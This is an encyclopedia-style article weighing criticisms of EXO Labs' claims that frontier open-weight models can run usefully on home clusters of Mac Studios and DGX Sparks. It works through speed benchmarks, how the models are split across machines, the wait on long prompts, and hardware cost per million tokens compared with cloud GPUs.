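# Criticisms of Alex Cheema's Claims for Running Frontier AI on Home Computer Clusters

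## What Cheema claims and how a cluster of home computers runs a model

Most people use powerful AI language models over the internet, while the models run on specialised graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Some developers publish their models' parameters, the billions of trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. But the largest need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, more than almost any single consumer machine has. The open-source program exo gets round this limit by splitting a model across a cluster of several machines.

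Alex Cheema, the chief executive, and Mohamed Baioumy founded EXO Labs, the London company behind exo, in 2024. Cheema studied physics at Oxford and worked on distributed systems for cryptocurrency companies. He told VentureBeat in November 2024 that exo began as a way to speed up slow research runs on an old MacBook by using other devices he had lying around. The company also runs local.ai, a site that compares models and hardware by quality, completion time and cost, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Critics of Cheema's project, and of Mac clusters generally, say the clusters are too slow and cost more than GPUs or cloud services. They also question whether the clusters strengthen the case for open-weight frontier models.

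### What he says works now, and what he forecasts

Cheema's oldest claim is that people can run very large open models on hardware they own. "You don't need a H100 to run Llama-3-405b," he wrote on X, referring to Nvidia's data-centre GPU and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. He said two MacBooks and a Mac Studio would be enough. The post survives in an undated copy, Gold's *Running Llama-3-405b on Mac*. Its last line, in which Cheema says he is ready for the model, suggests that he wrote it before Meta released the weights in July 2024. His claim about capacity has held up, but in *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), a conference panel on local AI, he called his own 405B experiment too slow for practical use.

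The claim that clusters add speed as well as capacity is newer. EXO Labs now advertises speedups of up to 1.8 times on two devices and 3.2 times on four. In an older version of the same documentation, it told users that adding weaker devices would slow down an individual request but raise the cluster's total output. Between the two versions, EXO Labs changed how exo divides a model.

Cheema forecasts that local inference, meaning running models on one's own hardware, will become the default. He said so on the 2026 panel and gave a reason in a workshop at AI Engineer Europe, *Frontier AI at Home (literally)* (2026). He argued that for any one task, more intelligence brings large gains at first and then very little. Once a transcription is accurate, for example, a bigger model mostly adds delay. He said that if enough everyday tasks level off like this, almost all consumer work could move to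 local machines, even while scientific research continues to use enormous amounts of computing power. He estimated that a consumer product was about two years away, hoped it would be an appliance priced at $5,000, and would recommend buying now mainly to people who want to experiment. He still used Claude Opus and other cloud services, and made little use of his own cluster.

In July 2024 Cheema wrote on Hacker News that within three months exo would be "as simple as running Dropbox". At the 2026 workshop, an audience member offered a laptop to join the cluster. Discovery over Wi-Fi failed, so the team switched to a direct cable. The laptop also lacked a required setting and had a different version of macOS, but it finally ran a very small model. The setup was not as simple as running Dropbox, though a live demonstration on a conference network isn't a fair test of what a patient user could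 do at home.

### The demonstrations

The first large demonstration, in 2024, ran Llama 3.1 405B on two MacBook Pros. VentureBeat reported it alongside a newer cluster of four Mac minis and a MacBook Pro, which ran a much smaller coding model. In December 2024 EXO Labs moved on to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Its *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* describes eight Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 512 gigabytes.

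The developers then "went AWOL" for a while, as the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling put it. They resurfaced in October 2025 with a Mac Studio connected to a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer. Version 1.0 of exo came out on 18 December 2025. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) and *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025), both published that day, report tests on four Mac Studios. The largest model Geerling ran was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. His was an outside test, but he ran it on machines lent by Apple, not as a customer who had bought them.

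In 2026 Cheema ran GLM-5.1, a 754-billion-parameter model, on four Mac Studios at the European workshop. On the later panel he reported that Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, ran on four DGX Sparks.

By then Apple had also taken up clustering. In *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a session from its 2026 developer conference, an Apple researcher runs the trillion-parameter Kimi 2.6 on four Macs with Apple's MLX library and without exo. In August, Apple (2026) advertised its new Mac Studio partly on the ability to cluster. Because Mac clusters can run without exo, a complaint about them may not apply to exo, and a bug in exo is not evidence against the hardware.

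### How a model reads and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. During prefill, the model computes intermediate results for every token in every layer and stores them in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Decode uses this cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Software can also keep the cache between requests, so if a coding assistant always sends the same long instructions, the model only has to process them once. Cheema's emphasis on decode assumes this kind of reuse, but a new long document still has to go through prefill in full.

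To write one token, the GPU fetches from memory every parameter the model uses and does a little arithmetic with each. For a single user the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, then sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters used per token × bytes per parameter)

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At two bytes each, the parameters of GLM-5.1 take up about 1.5 terabytes, while the four-bit version that Cheema ran took up almost 400 gigabytes. Quantization can also reduce the quality of the model's output. Cheema warns that a large model reduced to one bit per parameter may be less useful than a smaller model stored more precisely.

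Mixture-of-experts models lower the other term because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, but all of them must be in memory because nobody knows in advance which ones the next token will need. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 335 gigabytes but reads only 18.5 per token, so a Mac Studio with a bandwidth of roughly 800 gigabytes per second could generate at most 43 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, uses every parameter for every token, so it reads about 200 gigabytes each time and could generate at most four tokens a second on the same machine. This is why Cheema credits mixture-of-experts models with making very large models practical on such machines.

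Bandwidth doesn't limit prefill in the same way, because the whole prompt is known from the start. The GPU fetches each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens together, so computing power becomes the limit instead. Cloud providers get the same effect in decode by batching many customers' requests, so that each read of the parameters is used for all of them.

How much a chip gains from this depends on its computing power relative to its bandwidth. In its DeepSeek post, EXO Labs compares Apple's M4 Max, with bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second and about 34 trillion operations per second, with Nvidia's RTX 4090, at 1,008 gigabytes and about 330 trillion operations per second. The company concludes that Apple's chips have a better balance for a single user because less of their computing power goes to waste. The RTX 4090 is still ahead on both measures, but it lacks the memory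 for a large model. If each parameter takes two bytes and two operations, and ignoring the KV cache, the M4 Max runs out of computing power at about 60 simultaneous requests and the RTX 4090 at about 330.

### One token, four machines

Suppose four Mac Studios share a model similar to DeepSeek V3, with sixty layers and 18.5 gigabytes to read per token. They can divide it in two main ways.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. The first Mac passes the token through layers 1 to 15 and sends the result to the second, which holds layers 16 to 30, and so on. The fourth produces the new token, and the process repeats. A home network can easily carry the data sent between machines, which Cheema put at around 32 kilobytes for a 70-billion-parameter model in the 2024 Hacker News thread. But with a single request, only one Mac works at a time. Each reads its quarter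 of the parameters in turn, which takes as long in total as reading them all on one machine with enough memory. The cluster can hold a bigger model, but it doesn't speed up a single request, and sending data between machines makes it slightly slower. With several requests in progress, each Mac can work on a different one, which can raise the cluster's total output but doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

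Tensor parallelism gives each machine a slice of every layer. All four Macs work on the same token at once, each reading only its own quarter of the parameters, so the reading takes a quarter of the time. But the Macs must communicate constantly, because none has the complete result of a layer until all four have combined their partial results. Cheema counts two such exchanges per layer, or 120 per token in a sixty-layer model. Before December 2025, each exchange between Macs took about 0.3 milliseconds, which adds up to 36 milliseconds per token, longer than one machine takes to read all the parameters.

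RDMA over Thunderbolt, which Apple introduced in macOS 26.2, removed most of that delay. It moves data straight from one Mac's memory to another's and bypasses most of the operating system. Cheema reports a delay in single-digit microseconds, about a hundredth of the old figure. Geerling gives a more cautious "< 50μs". The difference matters somewhat, as the arithmetic for the example shows:

| Arrangement | Reading parameters | Communication | Total per token |
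|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac with enough memory | 23 ms | none | 23 ms |
| Four Macs, pipeline, 0.3 ms delay | 23 ms | 1 ms | 24 ms |
| Four Macs, tensor, 0.3 ms delay | 6 ms | 36 ms | 42 ms |
| Four Macs, tensor, 0.05 ms delay | 6 ms | 6 ms | 12 ms |
| Four Macs, tensor, 0.005 ms delay | 6 ms | 0.6 ms | about 6 ms |

These idealised figures leave out computation and the time the data spends on the cable. At the 50 gigabits per second that Geerling gives for Thunderbolt in practice, 32 kilobytes take only about five microseconds to send. Communication time therefore depends mostly on the delay per exchange, and a cable with more capacity but the same delay would hardly help. EXO Labs' advertised 3.2-fold speedup on four machines is possible according to these calculations.

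However, the claim holds for fewer machines than "hardware you own" suggests. RDMA requires Macs with Thunderbolt 5. In Geerling's set-up, every Mac had to be cabled to every other, and the practical maximum was four. Connecting older laptops over Wi-Fi adds capacity but doesn't make the model run faster.

Pairing a DGX Spark with a Mac divides the work by phase instead. The Spark handles prefill because it has more computing power, and the Mac handles decode because it has more memory bandwidth. The Spark has to send the KV cache to the Mac over the network, which became the bottleneck when Cheema's team first tried this over Wi-Fi at the workshop.

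### Where the criticism appeared

The July 2024 launch thread on Hacker News is the best-documented exchange, because the critics were writing about exo itself and Cheema answered them under the handle "alexandercheema". A user called dcreater was disappointed that there were no speed figures. Cheema replied that the launch had taken the team by surprise and that much work remained. When another user, mg, imagined a worldwide network of volunteers' machines, Cheema said that over the internet "latency will kill you". He kept to that limit in a 2025 talk, *Large Scale AI on Apple Silicon*, telling a questioner that EXO Labs was working on private, trusted clusters and leaving public networks to others.

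Two more Hacker News threads followed in December 2025. A user called guiand started the larger one, *macOS 26.2 enables fast AI clusters with RDMA over Thunderbolt* (2025), on 12 December. The other was about Geerling's test. Most of the objections in both are to Apple's hardware or local AI in general. In the larger thread, one commenter mentions exo in passing, describing it as slow but able to scale with simultaneous requests. The surviving copies of both threads leave out most usernames, so many of these remarks can't be traced to an author.

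The record is thinnest for Reddit, where some of the harshest remarks about exo come from people who say they used it. Those remarks are available only second-hand, in *Exo turns a stack of Macs into one AI supercomputer*, an article by Valiukas, a consultant who read about a dozen threads on r/LocalLLaMA and r/LocalLLM. He quotes users who found exo good enough for demonstrations but not for daily work. He gives neither handles nor dates, and he notes that some of the complaints predate version 1.0. The quotes are evidence that some users were frustrated, but poor evidence about the current software. The record for X is also thin, because copies and press reports exist for Cheema's announcements there but not for the replies.

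Audience members at Cheema's 2026 workshop raised several objections in person, and his answers are on record alongside them, though the questioners are anonymous. One argued that fitting a large model into a Mac's memory does not make the model run fast, and Cheema agreed.

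## The objection that home clusters are too slow

exo's first users had to find out for themselves how fast it was. In the July 2024 launch thread on Hacker News, where dcreater had complained about the lack of speed figures, a user called pierrefermat1 asked for benchmarks on common hardware. Another, festive-minsky, supplied one. Two MacBook Pros, an M2 with 64 gigabytes of memory and an M3 with 128, ran at exactly the same speed as the M2 alone. Cheema asked for a GitHub issue and said there was a lot the team would like to improve. pierrefermat1 called the result "hilariously bad" and asked why the developers hadn't caught it before launch.

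These critics were writing about exo itself, and the complaint about missing benchmarks was fair. At the time, exo used pipeline parallelism, in which the machines take turns. Two similar Macs should therefore generate text at about the speed of one, so festive-minsky hadn't found a bug. The project's description promised that users could run larger models, but it didn't promise more speed.

EXO Labs published its own figures that December in *Transparent Benchmarks*. A small Llama model generated 49.3 tokens per second on one M4 Pro Mac, 44.4 on two and 39.7 on three. The company acknowledged that adding machines slowed a single request. With several requests in progress, total output rose from 49.3 tokens per second on one Mac to 95.7 on two and 108.8 on three, which helps someone summarising many documents.

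Cheema had already conceded in the launch thread that latency rules out splitting a model over the internet. If each message between homes took 50 milliseconds, a four-machine pipeline would spend 200 milliseconds per token on messages and could not exceed five tokens per second. Tensor parallelism, with 120 exchanges per token, would need six seconds per token.

### Eight Mac minis against the bandwidth limit

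The DeepSeek demonstration of December 2024 gives the first results for very large models. It ran on eight Mac minis, each with an M4 Pro chip that can read 273 gigabytes per second from memory. In a pipeline only one machine reads at a time, so the highest possible speed in tokens per second is 273 divided by the gigabytes read per token. The table compares this limit with the speeds EXO Labs measured, with every model stored at four bits per parameter.

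| Model | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 18.5 GB | 14.8 | 5.37 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | 7.8 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 202.5 GB | 1.35 | 0.88 | 65% |

The critics were right about Llama 405B, and better software could not have made it fast enough. A 400-token answer, about 300 words, took more than seven minutes and would have taken five even at the hardware's maximum speed. DeepSeek ran at 5.37 tokens per second, or about four words per second, which is roughly as fast as many adults read. That is tolerable for a short chat but much less so for a model that reasons before it answers, because 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take six minutes.

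DeepSeek also fell furthest short of its ceiling. Reading the parameters accounts for 68 milliseconds per token, but each token took 186. Eight handoffs at 0.3 milliseconds would add only 2.4, so most of the remaining time probably went on software overhead. Cheema describes an example of such overhead in the workshop transcript, AI Engineer's *Frontier AI at Home* (2026), where he says a Qwen 3.5 model ran about 50% slower on Apple chips than his team's calculations predicted. The software was launching many small GPU programs separately, and merging them made the model 30% faster.

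### Whether four Macs are faster than one

In Cheema's sixty-layer example, communication without RDMA takes 36 milliseconds per token. That would limit four Macs using tensor parallelism to 28 tokens per second, even if computation took no time.

RDMA over Thunderbolt raises that limit, though accounts differ on how far. Geerling reports a latency of less than 50 microseconds per exchange, and at 50 the limit is about 167 tokens per second. Cheema reports single-digit microseconds, and at 5 the limit is above 1,600. The two reports are compatible because Geerling gives only an upper bound. Weinbach reports a 99% reduction in latency, which agrees with Cheema. He also puts the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection and 25 with RDMA. That saves 160 milliseconds per token, far more than the 36 in Cheema's example, so either ordinary networking added more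 delay than Cheema assumed or the slower set-up divided the model differently.

Faster communication makes a speedup possible, but the size of that speedup is less certain. EXO Labs claims up to 3.2 times on four machines. In the December 2025 Hacker News thread on RDMA, a commenter writing as a developer of MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, reported "as much as 3.5x" for decode on four machines. Neither says which model produced the figure.

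Geerling's test offers an outside check on the benefit of adding Macs, if exo's speed on four Macs is compared with its own speed on one. On Qwen3 235B, exo went from 19.5 tokens per second on one Mac to 31.9 on four, which is 1.6 times as fast. For DeepSeek V3.1 the gain was 1.5 times. Geerling's charts also include llama.cpp, another open-source program for running models, which did not support RDMA. According to AppleInsider, llama.cpp's speed on Qwen3 235B fell from 20.4 tokens per second on one Mac to 15.2 on four. exo was therefore more than twice as fast as llama.cpp on four Macs, but that ratio compares two programs and doesn't measure the benefit of adding Macs.

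The shortfall can be explained by supposing that adding Macs divides the time spent reading parameters but leaves the rest of the time per token unchanged. Qwen3 235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, and EXO Labs lists Geerling's run as 8-bit, so each token requires reading about 22 gigabytes. An M3 Ultra, at 819 gigabytes per second, takes 27 milliseconds to read that much. exo took 51 milliseconds per token on one Mac, which leaves 24 milliseconds for everything else. The last column of the table shows the speeds that would result under this assumption, for Qwen3 and for DeepSeek at four bits per parameter.

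| Model | Macs | exo, measured tokens per second | Expected if only reading gets faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 19.5 | baseline |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | 1 | 21.1 | baseline |
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | 2 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | 4 | 32.5 | 32.8 |

The fit is close enough to suggest that the cluster divided the reading almost perfectly and that communication took very little time. Qwen3 235B has 94 layers, so it needs 188 exchanges per token. At 50 microseconds each, those exchanges would have limited four Macs to about 25 tokens per second. The measured speed of 31.9 supports Cheema's lower figure for the delay, unless splitting the model also shortened some of the other work.

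By the same arithmetic, a 3.2-fold speedup on four machines requires reading to take about 92% of the time on one. A large dense model could meet that condition. Llama 405B at four bits would need about 247 milliseconds of reading per token on an M3 Ultra. With another 25 milliseconds of overhead, going from one Mac to four would raise its speed from roughly 4 tokens per second to 11 or 12, a 3.1-fold gain. So EXO Labs' figure is believable for models that are very slow on one machine. For the mixture-of-experts models that Cheema recommends for Macs, the outside evidence supports about half that speedup. Geerling used prerelease software, so later versions may do better.

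Geerling considered 32 tokens per second "definitely fast enough for vibe coding", meaning having a model write code from loose instructions. Cheema was less positive about his own cluster at the AI Engineer workshop. He estimated that four Mac Studios would run the newest large model at about 20 tokens per second, compared with the 50 or so that cloud users are used to, and said the lower speed was "not acceptable for a lot of people". He and the critics mostly agree about how fast the clusters are now but differ about how soon that will change.

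### Long prompts

They disagree more sharply about the wait before the answer begins. One commenter on Geerling's test, in the December 2025 Hacker News thread, wanted Apple to add hardware that would bring prefill closer to the speed of an Nvidia RTX 3090 or 4090. Another, in the larger thread that month, doubted that Mac clusters would scale well for prefill, which the commenter called "context processing". Both were criticising Apple's hardware, not exo. The MLX developer said that tensor parallelism speeds up prefill too, and that delays between machines matter less during prefill.

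Cheema argues that "prefill doesn't actually matter that much" for local use because the KV cache can be reused. In his view, benchmarks with very long prompts exaggerate the problem by measuring a cold start, which is rare in a well-designed assistant.

Tokens per second can be misleading because it leaves out the wait before text appears. In a guide published by FamilyKit, a user with a single M1 Max Mac describes waiting 15 to 20 seconds for text while the speed counter showed 57 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about five seconds to generate, but including the wait lowers the effective speed to 12 to 15 tokens per second.

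Marzuki (2026), in *qMLX*, describes a worse case, also on one Mac and without exo. He was coding on an M3 Ultra with a model called DS4 Flash. Once a conversation passed 50,000 tokens, the model took three to five minutes to produce the first token of its answer to a simple follow-up question. He likened this to a batch job. He attributed the delay to how that set-up handled long prompts on his hardware, and switched to Qwen 3.5 122B.

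The new model then reread the entire conversation at every turn, for reasons unrelated to its speed. Part of its architecture keeps a running state that software can't rewind to an earlier point, so the cache in memory never worked. Marzuki counted 109 successful uses of a backup cache on disk and none of the memory cache. The disk cache also kept failing, because it required the saved text to match the new prompt byte for byte, and his assistant software was putting a unique message number near the top of every prompt. Everything after that number had to go through prefill again. He later found that when he interrupted a reply, the software discarded the text from the conversation history after the model had cached it, so the history no longer matched the cache.

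In a separate benchmark on oMLX, a site where users post results, an M3 Ultra processes prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for the same Qwen model at about 860 to 910 tokens per second. At that rate, 50,000 tokens take about a minute and 130,000 take about two and a half minutes, though probably longer in practice because prefill tends to slow down as prompts grow. If everything before it is in the cache, a new 1,000-token message takes a second or two. Marzuki says the repairs made the model usable after three weeks of debugging.

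His experience supports Cheema's argument about caching, but only for people whose software handles caching correctly. If a line near the top of the prompt changes between requests, the wait can grow from seconds to minutes, and the owner may not know why.

### Adding a DGX Spark

Caching can't help with text the model has never seen, so for that EXO Labs proposes pairing a Mac with a DGX Spark. The Spark has about four times the computing power of an M3 Ultra Mac Studio, while the Mac has three times the Spark's memory bandwidth. In EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, the Spark sends the KV cache to the Mac layer by layer, so the transfer overlaps with the computation.

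The headline says four times faster, but the company's results show 2.8 times. The Mac alone needed 5.57 seconds to read the prompt and 0.85 to write, and the pair needed 1.47 and 0.85. EXO Labs also lists the Spark alone as 1.9 times faster than the Mac, but its own times, 4.34 seconds against 6.42, give only 1.5. (The pair was 1.9 times faster than the Spark, which may be where the number came from.)

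The test conditions suited the method, since the model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small enough for either machine and read 8,192 tokens but wrote only 32, about 24 words. With a 500-token answer at the same speeds, the Mac alone would take 18.9 seconds and the pair 14.8, making the pair about 1.3 times as fast. The pair's total in the test is also exactly the Spark's reading time plus the Mac's writing time, with nothing added for the transfer. The company estimates that a prompt for this model must exceed about 10,000 tokens before computing hides the transfer completely, so a small delay would have been unsurprising.

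Cheema's team demonstrated the idea again live at the AI Engineer workshop with a Spark and a MacBook. After several failed attempts, the same research paper took 4.8 seconds on the two machines together and about seven on the MacBook alone, a speedup of roughly 1.5 times. The team had earlier reported a twofold gain on a large prompt. Neither demonstration shows that the method works for a frontier-sized model. The Spark must run the prompt through every layer, so it needs access to all the parameters. DeepSeek V3 takes up 335 gigabytes at four bits, and the Spark has only 128 gigabytes of memory. A buyer would need several Sparks or a way to stream the parameters from elsewhere.

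### What the 2026 Macs change

Apple's newer chips address prefill more directly. The M5 Ultra has dedicated circuits for the matrix multiplications that dominate prefill. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA*, published in October 2026, compares single Mac Studios running two dense models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Mistral Medium 3.5. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times sooner than the M3 Ultra and then generated text 1.6 times faster.

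A user's result also supports this. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists one M5 Ultra running a version of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. It processed a 128,000-token prompt at about 4,100 tokens per second, or about half a minute for the whole prompt, and generated output at 96.5 tokens per second. At the same processing speed, Marzuki's 50,000 tokens would take about 12 seconds, though he was using different models. Complaints about prefill from 2025 and early 2026 therefore describe the older machines better than the ones Apple now sells.

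Apple also ran Muse Spark Open, Meta's 816-billion-parameter model, on four M5 Ultras. The model uses 42 billion parameters per token. Even at four bits, it takes up about 493 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for one Mac with working memory included. With 8,192 tokens of context, the cluster generated 36.73 tokens per second, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), an article on a Korean site about Apple. KMUG also reports that four Macs produced the first token sooner than two.

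That is faster than the 28.3 tokens per second that exo reached with Kimi K2 on Geerling's four older Macs, but below Cheema's figure of 50 for the cloud. Memory bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle. Each M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes per second, so reading its quarter of the parameters needed for one token takes about 5 milliseconds, but each token took 27. The remaining 22 milliseconds are close to the 24 or 25 of overhead in Geerling's exo runs. Apple used its own MLX software without exo, so exo is probably not the main cause. Because exo also runs models through MLX, improvements to MLX could help both setups. Until the overhead falls, buying more Macs or faster memory will do little to speed up models like this one.

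### Who runs the benchmarks

At the AI Engineer workshop, Cheema announced a public benchmark site that could provide the figures people asked him for in 2024. It would collect thousands of results across models, machines and levels of quantization. He complained that advice on Reddit and Twitter mixes careful experiments with misleading ones. For example, someone may boast of running Kimi on a MacBook without mentioning that the model is using two experts per token instead of eight, which lowers its quality. He wanted to report quality, prefill time and energy use alongside tokens per second.

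local.ai, which EXO Labs now runs, appears to be that site. Its use of completion time is a real improvement on tokens per second, because a slow start counts against the result. But EXO Labs develops one of the programs that such a site would compare, and it has an interest in making local hardware look good. Its record is mixed. In 2024 it published results showing that its own software slowed down single requests. A year later it put "4x" above a table that showed 2.8.

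The conflict of interest would matter less if outsiders could repeat local.ai's tests. To allow that, local.ai would need to publish the exact model version, prompt length, cache state and software settings for every result, along with a one-machine baseline for every cluster. Geerling published his full results, including those for llama.cpp, and readers needed exo's one-machine figures to work out that four Macs gave him 1.6 times the speed of one.

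## The objection that home clusters cost too much

In the larger Hacker News thread of December 2025, one commenter wrote that each time expensive Mac Studios tempted them, "I just calculate how much inference I can buy for that amount", and the hardware was never a good deal. The comment was about Apple's hardware, not exo or Cheema, but the two reviewers who tried exo on four Mac Studios that month reached similar conclusions. Geerling wrote that he could not justify spending almost $40,000 on such a cluster. Weinbach said that buying one just to run Kimi K2 Thinking for himself would make no sense because buying tokens is cheaper.

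One commenter in the thread replied that metered services change how people work. They found quotas and pay-as-you-go bills so unnerving that they used the services less. On their own hardware, they ran jobs with thousands of requests and a billion tokens at about the same cost as leaving it idle. Another commenter conceded that renting is probably always cheaper for intensive work but said buyers mostly want to keep control of their data. Weinbach's defence was that production companies and engineering teams often already own Mac Studios and could connect them.

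### What a million tokens costs at home

A $40,000 cluster generating 30 tokens per second, roughly what Geerling got from Kimi K2 Thinking, would produce 2.84 billion tokens if it ran continuously for three years. The hardware would then cost about $14 per million tokens. If the cluster generated tokens only 10% of the time, the hardware would cost $141 per million.

Even 10% utilization is heavy use for one person, since the cluster would generate text for 2.4 hours a day, or about 190,000 words. Someone who asks for fifty 400-token answers a day uses the cluster less than 1% of the time and pays about $1,800 per million tokens.

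Electricity adds little to the cost. Weinbach's cluster drew less than 450 watts at its peak, which comes to about 83 cents per million tokens at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Geerling measured less than 10 watts for an idle Mac, so if the cluster is in use 10% of the time, idle power adds at most another 67 cents per million tokens.

The commenter with the batch jobs was right that extra tokens cost almost nothing once the hardware is paid for. But at 30 tokens per second, a billion tokens would take more than a year. Jobs of that size need a smaller model or many requests running at once.

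Weinbach's defence also holds, except that few offices buy Macs with enough memory for these models unless they already plan to run them. In 2025, upgrading an M3 Ultra from 96 gigabytes to 512 cost $4,000, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Upgrading to 256 cost $1,600. For a cluster like Geerling's, with two machines of each size, the extra memory costs $11,200, or about $4 per million tokens at full use.

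Clustering raises the cost of running a model that fits on one machine. DeepSeek V3.1 at four bits fits on a single 512-gigabyte Mac. Geerling's four Macs ran it about 1.5 times as fast as one, for 3.4 times the price. The cost of a cluster can therefore be justified only for models too large for one machine, or for people who will pay extra for speed.

Newer Macs are faster, but memory has become so expensive that they cost about the same per token as older ones. An M3 Ultra with 512 gigabytes cost $9,499 in March 2025. Apple withdrew that option a year later, during a memory shortage. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple restored it with the M5 Ultra on 28 October 2026, at $22,299. TechRadar calculates that Apple now charges 3.9 times as much per gigabyte for the upgrade from 96 to 512 gigabytes, although one commenter in the December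 2025 thread had imagined that Apple's stable supply chain would make Macs the economical choice during the shortage.

Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on either two M5 Ultras with 512 gigabytes each, for $44,598, or four with 256 gigabytes each, for $43,196. The table uses the cheaper four-machine set and the 36.73 tokens per second that Apple reached on four machines. It covers only hardware costs, over three years.

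| Set-up and model | Price | Tokens per second | Per million tokens, always busy | Per million tokens, 10% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four M3 Ultras, Kimi K2 Thinking | $40,000 | 30 | $14 | $141 |
| Four M3 Ultras, GLM-5.1 (Cheema's estimate) | $40,000 | 20 | $21 | $211 |
| Four M3 Ultras, DeepSeek V3.1 | $39,596 | 32.5 | $13 | $129 |
| One M3 Ultra, DeepSeek V3.1 | $11,699 | 21.1 | $6 | $59 |
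| Four M5 Ultras, Muse Spark Open | $43,196 | 36.73 | $12 | $124 |

These figures are based on the machines being worthless after three years, which is too harsh. Geerling points out that Mac Studios would still be good workstations if the AI boom ended. If the owner could sell the hardware for half its purchase price, the costs in the table would halve.

### What the same tokens cost in a data centre

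SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H100 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* estimates what a very large cloud company pays to run DeepSeek R1 on chips it owns. R1 has the same size and structure as the DeepSeek model in Geerling's test. At July 2026 prices, running it on Nvidia's H100 cost $0.38 per million tokens, with about 154 simultaneous users each receiving 28 tokens per second.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the $13 for the Macs, because it seems to count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. The page labels it a cost per output token in one place and per total token in another, but the figures for AMD's competing chip, the MI325X, suggest that it covers total tokens. A server with eight MI325X chips, at $1.10 per chip per hour, would cost $8.80 an hour. If it wrote 28 tokens per second for each of 27 users and read eight tokens for every one it wrote, as in this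 test, the cost would be $0.36 per million total tokens, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of $0.38. Counting only the written tokens would give more than $3.

If the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, the H100 costs about $3.40 per million tokens, compared with $13 for Macs in constant use and $129 for Macs in use 10% of the time. The real gap is wider because the Mac figures leave out the time spent processing prompts.

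The $3.40 is an owner's cost. A cloud provider's prices also have to cover its profit and its chips' idle hours, though it can sell below cost to win customers. A cloud customer pays only for the tokens used, while a cluster's owner also pays for idle hours. The always-busy cluster in the example would be cheaper only if a provider charged more than about $15 per million written tokens for the same model. For a cluster at 10% use, the price would have to exceed $140.

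Another commenter in the December thread suggested using cheap inference while technology companies subsidise it, and buying hardware when the subsidies end. SemiAnalysis' estimate suggests that the end of subsidies wouldn't make home clusters much more competitive, at least for open models, because providers could charge several times less than $15 and still cover the cost of their chips.

Most of the gap comes from batching. Spread over three years, Geerling's cluster costs $1.51 an hour before electricity, and SemiAnalysis puts an H100 at $1.17. The Macs have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Their memory bandwidth is almost equal, at about 3.3 terabytes per second for the four Macs together. But the H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second, and each M3 Ultra only a few dozen trillion. A single user leaves most of the H100's computing power idle,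 while serving 154 users at once uses it to generate tokens for paying customers.

Weinbach estimated that a server with Nvidia's B200 chips would have at least 50 times the throughput of his Mac cluster at 50 times the power, so the two would use about the same energy per token. At SemiAnalysis' price of $1.73 per chip per hour, the server would cost about nine times as much to run as the Macs if it has the usual eight chips. Its tokens would cost about $3 per million, compared with $17 for the Macs at the 25 tokens per second that Weinbach measured. But the Macs are far cheaper for one person who wants a machine to themselves, because that person can't use 50 times the throughput.

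Xue and Hung (2025) call a cluster of M2 Ultra Mac Studios cost-efficient for running a private service for one person or a small group. They ran DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from Databricks, on the cluster.

### Macs and other desktop machines

A home buyer can't get an H100 at a cloud company's price, so other desktop machines are a fairer comparison. The DGX Spark price below is Cheema's approximate figure from April 2026 for an ASUS version.

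| Machine | Price | Memory | Price per gigabyte | Bandwidth per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 2025 | $9,499 | 512 GB | $19 | 86 GB/s |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio | $10,799 | 256 GB | $42 | 111 GB/s |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio | $22,299 | 512 GB | $44 | 54 GB/s |
| DGX Spark | $4,000 | 128 GB | $31 | 68 GB/s |

In 2025 the Mac was the cheapest way to buy a lot of memory. If the Spark's price has held, the Spark now costs less per gigabyte than either M5 Ultra Mac, although the 256-gigabyte Mac offers more bandwidth for the money. Macs are still much cheaper per gigabyte than Nvidia's larger DGX Station, which has 748 gigabytes and sells for about $91,100, or $122 per gigabyte.

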